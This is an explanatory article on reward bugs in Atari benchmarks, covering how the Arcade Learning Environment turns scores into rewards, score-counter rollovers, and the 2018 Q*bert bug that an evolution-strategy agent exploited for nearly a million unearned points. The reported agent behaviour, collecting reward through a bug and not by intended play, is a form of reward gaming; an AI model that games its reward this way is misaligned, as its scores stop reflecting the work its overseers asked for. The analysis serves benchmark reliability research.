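# Reward bugs in Atari games and their effect on reinforcement-learning benchmarks

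## How an Atari game becomes a benchmark with a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For more than a decade, researchers have compared RL methods by their agents' scores in games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. They run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE uses an emulator, a program that imitates the console so that the original game code runs on a modern computer. ALE turns changes in the game's score into rewards for the agent.

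A game score measures an agent's skill only if the software computes and reads the score correctly. A fault in either task, called a reward bug, can award points for nothing, take earned points away or freeze the game, so that the published score differs from what the play should have earned. Even a correct score is not necessarily a good measure of skill. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warned that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. This is not a reward bug, because the score is accurate, but people can argue about what that score is worth.

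The agent receives images of the screen but not the rules of the game. After each action, it gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Most agents also discount future rewards during training, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the reward is the agent's only information about which outcomes are good, points from a bug train it in the same way as points from skilful play.

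### One step through ALE

In Q*bert, for example, the player hops across a pyramid of cubes. The player scores by changing cubes to their destination colour, defeating enemies and completing levels, according to the Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE. Suppose the agent chooses to move down and to the right. This is one of 18 possible actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the fire button pressed or not pressed. ALE passes the action to Stella, an open-source Atari 2600 emulator. Stella runs the ROM, a file containing the game code copied from a cartridge, for a few frames, each lasting a sixtieth of a second. The game code moves the character, recolours the cube and adds points to a counter in the console's 128 bytes of memory. ALE then reads the counter, subtracts its value after the previous step, and returns the difference to the agent as the reward, along with a new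 image. If the counter has gone from 1,250 to 1,275, the reward is 25.

The published descriptions agree on this. *The Arcade Learning Environment* attributes the work to a "game-handling layer" that identifies the accumulated score and whether the game has ended, and it defines the reward game by game, typically as the difference in points between frames. Machado and colleagues give the same definition, and they take as the main measure of performance the sum of all rewards in an episode, which is one play of the game. If s(t) is the score after step t and r(t) the reward for that step, then

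r(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1)

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = s(T) − s(0)

A sample program in the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017) adds up the values that the function `act` returns on each call until the game is over, then prints the total as the episode's score.

The sum of an episode's rewards depends only on the first and last readings of the score counter. If ALE misreads the counter once and reads it correctly at the next step, the error in the first reward is cancelled by an equal and opposite error in the next. The episode's total is still correct, but the agent has trained on two false rewards. Points that the game program wrongly adds to the counter stay there and count in full toward the total.

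ALE has no general method for recognising a score. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that its developers had to find where each game keeps its score in memory and which conditions end an episode. Version 0.4 covered 61 games, and the current version covers more than 100. The Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, a guide for a sister project for other consoles, gives an idea of the work. The person adding a game supplies a starting state, a reward function, a condition for the end of play and a file listing the game's variables by memory address.

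The code needs the right number format as well as the right address. A byte can hold either a binary number from 0 to 255 or two decimal digits, with four bits for each. In the decimal format, a byte with the digits 2 and 5 means 25, but code that reads it as binary returns 37.

### Settings between the agent and the game

Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most researchers use ALE through libraries such as Gymnasium or Dopamine, and that ALE and the libraries each add their own options. Several of these options affect which rewards an agent receives and how long it can collect them.

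Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for several frames, most commonly four. This simplifies learning and speeds up emulation, and the reward for each step covers the change in score over all the repeated frames. Because the Atari 2600 often drew an object only on every other frame, the software merges two successive frames into one. It then stacks the latest four merged images so that the agent can tell which way things are moving. When Castro varied the skipping and stacking for DQN (Deep Q-Network, the 2015 agent that first reached human-level scores in a large share of the games), performance changed considerably.

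Many games give the player several lives. ALE normally ends an episode at game over, when the last life is gone, and stops emulating until the researcher's program sends a reset. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this is because some games restart by themselves or at the press of a button, so an agent could otherwise play on into a new game. A researcher can also end training episodes whenever the agent loses a life. Mnih and colleagues did this for DQN to teach the agent that losing a life is bad, though their evaluation episodes still ran to the end of the game. Machado and colleagues recommend using game over alone. They doubt that the extra signal helps, and using it requires knowledge of the particular game. Castro found that Dopamine and Gymnasium leave the option off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on.

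Some games also stay frozen until the agent presses a button or moves the joystick. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight of them, including Breakout and Tennis. While the game is frozen, the agent gets no reward and the episode does not end. Six of the eight need another press after every lost life. Someone who did not know this could easily mistake Breakout's normal behaviour for a crash.

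Two other settings exist because the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Each game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always produce the same result, so an agent can reach a high score by memorising one good sequence of actions without looking at the screen. Mnih and colleagues countered this with random idle starts, in which the software does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the beginning of each episode so that play begins from varying positions. Everything after the start remains predictable.

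Sticky actions spread the randomness over the whole episode. At each frame, with a probability of 0.25 by default, ALE ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. The developers chose 0.25 because it was the highest value at which human play-testers could not feel any lag in the controls. If a memorised sequence changes the action on ten successive frames, all ten changes take effect on time with a probability of 0.75^10, or about 6%. Sticky actions probably also hinder any exploit (behaviour that collects reward through a bug or an unintended feature) that depends on exact timing, but not one that only requires the agent to be in the right place. Versions of an environment with names ending in "v5" have sticky actions at 25%, while those ending in "v4" have none. The Farama Foundation cautions that the 25% setting can lower an agent's performance, so a fair comparison has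 to take the settings into account.

Reward clipping, the last of these settings, limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 during training. Point values vary widely between games, and clipping lets researchers train on all of them with one learning rate. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the agent learns only whether its score went up, went down or stayed the same. As Castro notes, it can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

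Because of clipping, a bug that awards a million points in a single step gives the learning agent no more reward than one ordinary point. The agent gets far more reward from a bug that awards a few points over and over. Evaluation uses neither clipping nor discounting, so the full million appears in the reported score.

### From raw points to a ranking

Raw scores from different games cannot go into one average, because a thousand points may be a triumph in one game and trivial in another. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

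human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the agent's score, "random" is the score of a player that picks actions at random, and "human" is a human score chosen as a reference. Random play therefore scores 0% and the human scores 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 5,200, the agent's result is 5,000 / 1,000, or 500%. In most papers, the human score comes from the games tester whom Mnih and colleagues employed for their 2015 work on DQN. SABER, an evaluation standard from 2019, uses human world records instead.

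If a bug adds B points to the agent's score without changing the two baselines, the normalised score rises by B / (human − random). In the example above, 10,000 unearned points would add 1,000 percentage points. In a game where the human beats random play by 50,000 points, the same bug would add 20 percentage points.

Researchers then combine the normalised scores of many games and rank their methods by the result. The usual set has 57 games. Running all of them takes a lot of computation, so Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) selected a subset of five, called Atari-5, from which they could estimate the median score over the full set to within 10%. A game, and any bug in it, carries much more weight in a set of five than in a set of 57. Rankings are sensitive to the choice of games even without bugs. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that builds on it, over several subsets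 and found that which agent ranked higher could change from one subset to another.

ALE is old by the standards of the field, and Castro reports a general sense that it is saturated, because further gains in score are hard to get. The usual training run of 200 million frames is about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Some agents now exceed the human baseline after 400,000 frames, or less than two hours of play. Castro argues that ALE remains valuable for studying how agents learn, partly because professional designers made the games for people to enjoy and had no stake in RL research. He also wants researchers to report results game by game and rely less on aggregate scores, which would make a suspicious result in one game easier to notice.

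*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses the environment to test vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, on 20 Atari games. The models played in 30-second windows with sticky actions off, with ten runs per game in each setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models. RL agents trained for a single game were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them. The set-up passes ALE's rewards to the model as short messages that it has received a positive or negative score, so a bug in those rewards would mislead a language model as it would an RL agent.

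### Where a fault can lie

A wrong reward can come from the game program, the emulator or the code that reads the score. A bug in the game program is in the original cartridge's instructions. The ROM is a copy of those instructions, so a perfect emulator would reproduce the bug, and anyone playing the cartridge on a real console could in principle run into it too.

An emulator fault occurs when the emulator handles an instruction or a piece of hardware differently from the console. Correct game code can then behave incorrectly, even though it works on the original console. If the fault is in the score-reading code, the game plays properly and the screen shows the right score, but the agent receives a different number. ALE's code also changes between releases. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* lists bug fixes from May 2025 to a new component for running many games at once, including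 one for a failure when the random seed was zero. That was not a reward bug, but it shows that developers are still fixing bugs in the software around the games.

Identifying the fault also requires knowing which version of the game is involved. Many Atari 2600 games, including Space Invaders and Pac-Man, are ports of arcade games that programmers rewrote for the console's different and much weaker hardware. The port has the same name and rules as the arcade original and looks roughly the same, but its code is different. A bug in one version therefore need not exist in the other, and a player's memory of the arcade machine is poor evidence about the game in ALE. This distinction matters for the bug that researchers reported in Q*bert in 2018.

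Even the Atari 2600 version of a game may exist in several forms. The release post *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7* explains that publishers sold the same game with different colour encodings in different parts of the world, and that these regional ROMs play similarly but can look very different. Since that release, ALE has accepted only ROMs whose digital fingerprint matches a published list, so two laboratories reporting a score in Breakout are much more likely to have run the same code.

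The game program and the score-reading code can also together produce a wrong reward. In a score rollover, the game's counter returns to zero after reaching its highest value. The agent may then receive a large negative reward, depending on how ALE's code for that game handles subtracting the old score from the new one.

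## Score counters that roll over to zero

An Atari game keeps its score in a fixed number of digits. A six-digit counter, for example, starts again from zero when the score passes 999,999. Stored in decimal format, this counter takes up three of the console's 128 bytes of memory. The programmers probably saw little reason to use a fourth byte for scores that hardly anyone would reach.

Many old console games have counters that can go out of range. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), which classifies glitches by the programming weakness that causes them, lists integer errors in all the Mario games it covers. In Super Mario Bros., for example, a player with 128 lives who loses one gets an immediate game over.

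A score counter that returns to zero does little harm on the console itself, because a player who sees it happen can add a million and carry on. The trouble in ALE comes from the subtraction that turns scores into rewards. Suppose the counter stands at 999,950 and the agent earns 100 points. The true score is now 1,000,050, but the counter has room only for the last six digits and shows 50. The reward is therefore

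r = 50 − 999,950 = −999,900

If the agent gains g points as the counter rolls over, and the counter can show M different values (a million for six digits), the reward is g − M.

The lost million also stays lost. The rewards of an episode add up to the last reading of the counter minus the first, so

reported score = true score − M × (number of rollovers)

An agent that earns 1,050,000 points therefore gets a reported score of 50,000. A weaker agent that dies at 900,000 gets a reported score 18 times as high.

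Averaging over many episodes doesn't correct for rollover. If an agent's true scores are spread over several million points, the six digits left on the counter fall more or less evenly between 0 and 999,999, and their average is about 500,000. Doubling the agent's true scores would hardly change that average, and an agent that always finishes with 600,000 points would rank above it.

### Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender

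Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) encountered the fault, which they call "buffer rollover", while training Rainbow on Asterix. They describe it in an appendix to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, the paper that introduced SABER. In Asterix, the player collects objects for points and loses one of three lives by touching a lyre, according to the Farama Foundation's page on the game.

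With Toromanoff and colleagues' first implementation of Rainbow, the Asterix scores rose to a million and then suddenly collapsed to random values between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing the end of the counter many times before it died, although a collapse like this normally means that training has become unstable and the agent has got worse. The researchers found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender but give no scores for those games.

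They also saw this pattern in other researchers' Asterix results for Rainbow and for Ape-X, a system in which many copies of a game supply experience to one learner. In both, the score climbs to a million and then varies randomly. If they are right, readers can't tell from the published Asterix scores which agent played better. They inferred this from the reported scores and do not mention checking either agent's individual rewards. Their reading is still persuasive, because they had seen the same pattern in their own run. Unstable training could also make scores fall, but there is no obvious reason why that would happen only after the scores reached a million.

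Video Pinball is harder to interpret. The paper's main text attributes the almost identical scores of Ape-X, Rainbow and a third agent, IQN, to the 30-minute limit on episodes, because all three play until time runs out. Rollover could also produce similar scores, since it pulls the averages of very strong agents towards half a million. The paper does not separate the two explanations.

Rollover matters only when an agent plays well enough, and for long enough, to reach the counter's limit. In the five-minute episodes that Machado and colleagues used, an agent trained on 200 million frames averaged about 2,900 points in Asterix and 15,400 in Video Pinball. Toromanoff and colleagues combined Rainbow with IQN and scored 28,015 in Asterix with one copy of the game running and 274,491 with ten. SABER's 100-hour cap sets no practical time limit, which makes comparisons with human records fairer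 but also gives strong agents more time to roll the counter over.

### Signs of the same limit in other games

Three games may be an undercount, because agents in 2019 were not good enough to reach a million in most of the others. Better evidence comes from Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, who presented a method called Go-Explore. It keeps an archive of game states it has visited, returns to a promising one by restoring the emulator's saved state, and explores from there with random actions. They ran this exploration phase on 55 games and recorded the highest score that each run had reached at the end of an episode. In six games, the average over five runs was within 500 points of a million:

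| Game | Average of the best scores |
|---|---|
| Asterix | 999,500 |
| Road Runner | 999,900 |
| Q*bert | 999,975 |
| Frostbite | 999,990 |
| Yar's Revenge | 999,998 |
| Video Pinball | 999,999 |

Scores just below one million look like the top of a six-digit counter. If a game awards points only in multiples of 25, the highest score that fits is 999,975, and for multiples of 500 it is 999,500. *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations* (2020) reports 999,500 in Asterix for two planning agents, which choose their actions by searching ahead. Different methods would be unlikely to stop at the same score unless something in the software stopped them.

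Go-Explore's scores end up so close to the limit because of how it keeps records. After a run passes a million, the counter shows a low score, so Go-Explore keeps a run that ended just before reaching that point. Frostbite, Q*bert, Road Runner and Yar's Revenge therefore probably roll over too. The scores alone don't prove it, because a game could also stop adding points once its counter is full.

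Some games have no such limit at a million. The final Go-Explore agents averaged 1,422,628 in Centipede, and Ecoffet and colleagues mention no correction to that score. The game's counter may have more digits, or ALE's code for Centipede may discard negative score differences.

### Montezuma's Revenge above a million

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of underground rooms in search of keys and treasure. Points are rare, and for years most agents scored very little. Ecoffet and colleagues found that the score rolls over when it exceeds a million, and that ALE wrongly records the drop as a reward of about minus a million. They say no earlier agent had come close to triggering the fault in this game.

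They located the fault more precisely than Toromanoff and colleagues, who wrote that the emulator sends the negative reward. ALE produces the false reward when it interprets the new reading.

Ecoffet and colleagues patched ALE to remove the fault, and their main result depends on that patch. The version of Go-Explore that used some knowledge of the game, such as the current room and the keys held, produced agents that averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Without the patch, an episode with that score would have counted as 731,645, and the agents would have appeared to fall short of the record.

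Those agents played under the default limit of 400,000 frames, just under two hours. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play. Its counter would have rolled over some 40 times, and an unpatched ALE would have reported a score below a million, which would have been almost useless as a measure of how well the agent had played.

The ceiling also distorts comparisons with human records. If ALE can't report more than 999,999 and the record is 1.2 million, even a perfect agent can reach only about 83% of it.

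### What the learner sees and what the evaluator sees

How a rollover affects training depends on how the researchers treat large rewards. The explanation below is mostly reasoning, because neither Toromanoff and colleagues nor Ecoffet and colleagues report an experiment that trains the same agent with and without the rollover.

With reward clipping, the learner receives −1 at the rollover instead of +1. An Asterix agent that earns 500 points per object would collect 2,000 objects on the way to a million points, so the wrong reward would change its clipped total by 2 in about 2,000, or 0.1%. Rainbow replays steps it predicted poorly more often, which may give the rollover somewhat more influence, but probably not enough to make the agent avoid it. This fits the results of Toromanoff and colleagues, whose agent learned from clipped rewards and kept playing well while its reported scores collapsed.

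An agent that learns from raw rewards receives a penalty of nearly a million points when the score rolls over. The discount factor γ determines how much this penalty affects the estimated value of earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 999,900 points is discounted to about 366,000 when it is 100 steps ahead, and to about 118 when it is 900 steps ahead, which is a minute of play at four frames per step. With γ = 0.999, which Ecoffet and colleagues used for the final training of their agents, it is still about 406,000 at 900 steps.

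An agent trained on raw rewards has good reason to avoid the rollover if it learns to predict it. Its rewards can never add up to more than 999,999, so its best option is to stop scoring or lose its last life just below a million. Go-Explore's exploration phase and the planning agents in Asterix both ended up near that point. Neither was trained in the usual way on raw rewards, so their results are only indirect evidence of what a trained agent would do.

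Ecoffet and colleagues had a particular reason to worry about large rewards because they scaled rewards in the final training phase instead of clipping them. Their scaling factor brings the typical discounted sum of future rewards in a game to 10. If that sum were 10,000 points before scaling, the factor would be 0.001 and the rollover would appear as a reward of about −1,000, a hundred times the size of the typical sum. They write that the patch allowed algorithms to learn to score above a million.

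Evaluation uses raw scores, so every agent loses the full million when the counter rolls over, however it was trained. Researchers often save several versions of an agent during training and report the one with the highest score, so a rollover can also change which version they choose. If an early version reliably dies at 950,000 and a later one plays for several million points but averages 500,000 on the counter, the researchers would report the early version as their best, even though it is the weaker player.

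### Three ways to correct the reward

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring the negative reward. They report that, apart from rollovers, no reward in the 61 games fell below −1,000, so a program that discards only rewards far below that level should keep real penalties. The program also discards the points the agent earned in the rollover step, so the corrected score is slightly too low.

Adding the lost million back gives the exact reward. This requires knowing the size of the counter, since a four-digit counter would need 10,000 instead. The program also has to distinguish rollovers from other drops in score. If it added a million to every negative reward, a 5-point penalty would become a gain of 999,995. A safer rule adds the million only when the reward is very close to minus a million, for instance below −990,000. This also prevents the program from mistaking a restart at 700,000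 points for a rollover and awarding 300,000 unearned points.

Researchers can make either correction in their own code around ALE or patch ALE itself. A patch can give the exact reward to every program that uses the patched copy, but until other laboratories adopt it, their scores are not comparable with those from the patched version.

For the earlier example, in which the agent gains 100 points at the rollover and finishes with a true score of 1,050,000, the results are:

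| Treatment | Reward at the rollover | After clipping | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −999,900 | −1 | 50,000 |
| Ignore the negative reward | 0 | 0 | 1,049,900 |
| Add the million back | 100 | 1 | 1,050,000 |

The difference between the two corrections is negligible for comparing agents. Adding the million back is still better where the counter's size is known, because it also gives the learner the right reward.

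The correction has to come before clipping, because once −999,900 has become −1, it can't be distinguished from any other penalty. This is easy to get wrong, because ALE has had its own setting for limiting rewards since version 0.8.0, and when that setting is on, code outside ALE receives only the limited rewards.

None of these methods can correct an old result from the published score alone. A reported 50,000 could mean 50,000, 1,050,000 or 2,050,000 points. Researchers would need the individual rewards or a count of the rollovers to tell which.

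### Rollovers and related errors in current versions of ALE

The Farama Foundation's release notes, which run to version 0.12.0 (May 2026), list no fix for a score rollover in any game, and its general documentation doesn't warn about rollovers. For details of rewards, the Farama Foundation refers readers to the original game manuals, which describe how to earn points but not how ALE reads them.

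Developers can change code without mentioning it in the release notes, so the rollovers may have been fixed despite the missing entry. A researcher could easily test this directly with `setRAM`, a function for writing to the console's memory that ALE has had since version 0.7.0. They could set a game's counter just below a million, play until the next points arrive and check the reward. The test would be worth running on the games in the Go-Explore table as well as the four in which researchers have reported the fault.

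The release notes don't identify any other error in reading a score. They do record mistakes in how ALE recognised other parts of a game's state:

- **Q\*bert:** version 0.6.0, in 2017, fixed problems with the end of an episode.
- **Gravitar:** version 0.6.1, in 2019, fixed the detection of lives.
- **Chopper Command:** version 0.7.4, in 2022, fixed the signal that ends an episode.

The notes don't explain how these errors affected scores, but they can change a score even when ALE reads the counter correctly. If ALE ends an episode too early, the agent can't collect the points it would have earned afterwards. If ALE misses a game over and the game restarts, the counter might fall from 12,000 to zero. The agent would then receive a reward of −12,000, and the reported score would include only the points from the new game. The arithmetic is the same as in a rollover, but a restart can happen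 at any score, so a program that looks only for losses close to a million would miss it.

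## The Q*bert bug found in 2018

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) reported a bug in the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert that, unlike a score rollover, awards points the player has not earned. The agent they trained finished the first level and then collected almost a million points without reaching the second.

The three University of Freiburg researchers found the bug by accident while testing whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match the more specialised one that Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had applied to Atari games in 2017. An evolution strategy makes many random variations of an agent, tests them all, and moves the agent towards the variations that did best.

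### One round of the evolution strategy

The agent is a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which action it chooses for a given set of screen images. Its structure is almost the same as DQN's, but the training is very different. DQN learns from the reward after each step, while the evolution strategy uses only the total score of a whole episode. One round of training has four steps:

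1. The program makes 798 copies of the current network and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Each copy plays one episode.
3. The program sorts the copies by score and keeps the best 50.
4. It averages the random changes in those 50 copies, giving more weight to the higher-ranked ones, and adds the result to the current network.

If θ stands for the network's weights, σ for the size of the random changes and ε(i) for the random numbers in the copy that came i-th, the update is

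new θ = θ + σ × [w(1)ε(1) + w(2)ε(2) + … + w(50)ε(50)]

where w(i) is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), and the 50 values add up to 1. The winning copy therefore counts for about 8.2% of the average, the second for 6.8%, the tenth for 3.4% and the fiftieth for only 0.02%.

The size of a score matters only because it determines the copy's rank. A copy that scores a million points gets the same 8.2% as one that wins its round by 25 points. A single copy that finds a bug therefore changes the network only slightly, and the network is unlikely to learn the behaviour unless many copies find the bug or it turns up in many rounds.

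OpenAI's algorithm also ranks the copies, but it tests each random change together with its exact opposite. It then uses the results of all the copies to estimate the direction in which the score improves fastest, and a standard optimiser takes a step in that direction.

### The experiment and its scores

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. OpenAI had not published its code for Atari, so they wrote their own version with help from Salimans. They trained each algorithm from scratch three times on each game.

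A training run took ten hours on 400 processors. The researchers labeled this "5 hours", because 800 processors would have needed about half the time. They also saved each network after a fifth of the training time, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and labeled these saved networks "1 hour".

An episode could last at most 25,000 steps. At four frames per step, this is 100,000 frames, or just under 28 minutes of play. Episodes began with up to 30 idle steps and continued through all the player's lives. The researchers used raw scores, without reward clipping. After training, each network played 30 evaluation episodes.

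Over the eight games, the simple algorithm held its own. After the longer training, it was significantly better in nine of the 24 comparisons between runs and significantly worse in seven. The scores in Q\*bert, with the standard deviation over the 30 episodes after the ± sign, were:

| Algorithm and training time | Best run | Middle run | Weakest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 1 hour | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
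| Simple, 1 hour | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's, 5 hours | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |
| Simple, 5 hours | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

A standard deviation of zero means that all 30 episodes ended with the same score. This happened in nine of the 12 cases, so those networks probably made the same moves every time, however long the idle start was. The simple algorithm's weakest score after five hours is below all three of its scores after one hour, so at least one network got worse with longer training.

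### What happens after the first level

Normally, the game awards a bonus at the end of a level and moves on to the next. In the episodes with the bug, the agent completes the first level and keeps jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The next level doesn't start. Instead, the cubes blink and the score climbs quickly until the time limit ends the episode at close to a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens. They also describe another high-scoring trick in Q\*bert, in which the agent repeatedly lures an enemy off the pyramid.

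A score of 970,000 in 28 minutes is about 35,000 points a minute. The best network from OpenAI's algorithm scored 12,775 in a whole episode, which the bug would yield in about 22 seconds.

If Q\*bert's counter returns to zero at a million in ALE, as the Go-Explore scores suggest, the time limit also happened to end the episode just before a rollover. At the same rate, the agent would have earned about 1,048,000 points in 30 minutes, a common episode limit in other Atari research, but the recorded score would have been about 48,000. The researchers might then have noticed only an unusually good score.

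### Why the spread is larger than the mean

The best run scored 263,242 ± 433,050 over 30 evaluation episodes. The standard deviation is larger than the mean because the network could not trigger the bug reliably. It got a low score in 22 of the episodes and presumably got close to a million in the other eight.

The researchers don't list the individual scores, but a simple example comes close to their result. Suppose that eight episodes ended at 970,000 points and 22 at 5,000. Then

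mean = (8 × 970,000 + 22 × 5,000) / 30 ≈ 262,000

standard deviation = √[(8 × 707,667² + 22 × 257,333²) / 29] ≈ 434,000

The two numbers in the second formula are the distances of the high and low scores from the mean. Both distances are very large, so the standard deviation is large. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is only 5,000.

If a fraction p of the episodes reaches a very high score and the rest score almost nothing, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is about √((1 − p) / p). This ratio is greater than 1 whenever the bug works in fewer than half of the episodes. For eight episodes out of 30, the formula gives 1.66, and the published standard deviation and mean give 1.65. This match is good evidence that the run consisted of two groups of episodes, with hardly any scores in between.

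No episode therefore scored close to 263,242. The mean is also unstable because it depends almost entirely on how often the bug happens to work. If the bug had worked in five of the 30 episodes, the mean in the example would have been about 166,000.

Which algorithm did better depends on whether the scores are compared by mean or by median. The mean score of the simple algorithm's best network was about 20 times that of the best network from OpenAI's algorithm. But the OpenAI network scored 12,775 in every episode, which is probably more than the simple algorithm's network scored in most of its 22 low-scoring episodes. If only one episode of each were compared, OpenAI's algorithm would most likely have won.

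The failures also suggest that the bug depends on timing. The network's weights were the same in all 30 episodes, and the network always took the action it rated highest. The researchers describe only one source of variation, the idle start. If there was no other, the bug works after some delays and fails after others. Sticky actions would probably make the bug harder to trigger, but not harder to score points with once the cubes were blinking.

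### Why this method found the bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues argue that evolution strategies differ from ordinary RL methods in that they can explore more widely and can learn very different ways of playing in different runs. The Q\*bert scores fit this description. But the researchers did not train an ordinary RL agent under the same conditions, so their experiment can't show that such an agent would have missed the bug.

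Their comparison with OpenAI's algorithm, another evolution strategy, is also inconclusive. None of the three runs of OpenAI's algorithm scored more than 12,775, but their own algorithm found the bug in only one of three runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

The set-up probably helped the algorithm find the bug. The algorithm uses only an episode's total score, so it favours anything that keeps earning points until the time limit. In the later conference version of the paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues add that they kept the limit at 25,000 steps throughout training, which steered the search from the start towards networks that do well in long episodes. They give this as the main reason their version of OpenAI's algorithm got different scores from the original, which averaged only 147.5 in Q\*bert. They did not test this explanation separately, and it can't account for why only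 one of the two algorithms found the bug, since both had the same limit.

Raw rewards may have mattered less, because the bug gives many rewards in a row and an agent with clipped rewards could still have gained from it. The researchers link raw rewards to their agents' focus on high-scoring targets in Space Invaders and Alien, but not to the bug in Q\*bert.

The amount of practice is another plausible reason the bug turned up in training. The researchers write that training allowed up to thousands of rounds, and a thousand rounds would mean about 800,000 episodes. Few people have finished the first level of Q\*bert that many times, and people who play normally have no reason to vary their moves at random.

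Press reports were more confident about the cause. The website Geeks Are Sexy wrote that the bug apparently came to light only because the program did not use reinforcement learning, and described evolution strategies as a search through every possible sequence of options. The program actually tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, since four directions allow about a trillion sequences of just 20 jumps. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* also credited the evolutionary method.

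The algorithm learned only from episode scores, but other coverage treated the result as misconduct. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) referred to "underhanded tricks".

### Game program or emulator?

When the news reached AtariAge, a forum for owners of Atari consoles, some members suspected that the emulator was at fault. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on 28 February, one member thought faulty emulation was more likely than a bug that nobody had seen before. In another thread, which mckafka99 (2018) started the next day, a member who had tried and failed to reproduce the bug raised the same possibility. The suspicion was reasonable, because ALE used an old version of Stella.

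A replay on a real console provided much better evidence. In late March, a member called gsampson35 announced that someone had found the bug, and a few days later he explained how he had triggered it on his own console. He followed the agent's moves through the first level, paused for a split second when the level ended, then moved again. He had posted a video of the result. The July 2018 conference version by Chrabaszcz and colleagues also reports that the bug "has since been reproduced on the original Atari console".

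Details on the hobbyist website Atari Compendium explain why others had trouble. If the player repeats the agent's moves without the pause, on a real console or in Stella, a red version of the enemy Coily appears, the empty pyramid disappears and the next level begins normally. With the pause, the player can stay on the blinking pyramid and keep scoring, or return to normal play by jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left. If Q\*bert reaches the top of the pyramid, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets.

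The replay rules out the emulator as the cause. ALE's score-reading code cannot be responsible either, because the level visibly fails to end and the game itself adds the points. The fault must therefore be in the program on the cartridge. The evidence for this comes from hobbyists and their videos, not a controlled test, but the researchers accept it and the accounts agree on the important points.

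According to the Atari Compendium, Q\*bert's score counter rolls over to zero at 100,000 points. ALE could not have reported totals near a million from such a counter unless its code corrected for the rollover.

Warren Davis, who programmed the arcade original, commented on the bug on Twitter, according to Knight in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes him as saying that it "certainly doesn't look right" but that he didn't think the arcade version would behave in the same way. Davis also said that he was not familiar with the code of the Atari 2600 port, which Parker Brothers published in 1983, so his comment doesn't help explain what is wrong with that version.

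The researchers used the Atari 2600 game in OpenAI Gym, a library that runs it through ALE. Both articles describe this version misleadingly, Knight's as a PC port and the BBC's as an updated version.

The BBC article also states that no human player is believed to have found the tricks before, but at least two forum members remembered seeing the bug earlier. One wrote that he had seen the blinking mode once on a real console without knowing how he had triggered it. The other, FujiSkunk, had met the bug often enough to recognise it as a fault in the game, although he could never produce it at will. He remembered that it involved moving the joystick while the game was awarding the end-of-level bonus, and he was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the pyramid at the time. Both wrote after the story appeared, so their memories are weak evidence that the bug was already known, but FujiSkunk's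 description agrees with the only detailed explanation anyone has proposed.

### A possible cause

The cause of the bug is still unknown. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not explain it, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms that retells the case, also describes it as unknown. In July 2020, forum member ChildOfCv replied in LS650's thread with a theory based on the game's code.

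The theory begins with a smaller bug that makes Coily move two squares at once. Coily's movement follows a countdown through 14 animation states. At state 7, the game chooses his next square by comparing his position with Q\*bert's, and at state 0 it moves him there. When a level ends, the game sets the state to 32, which freezes him. If he has already passed state 7 by then, he has a target square but has not yet moved to it. When the countdown resumes, he passes state 7 again, and the game moves the target another square towards Q\*bert.

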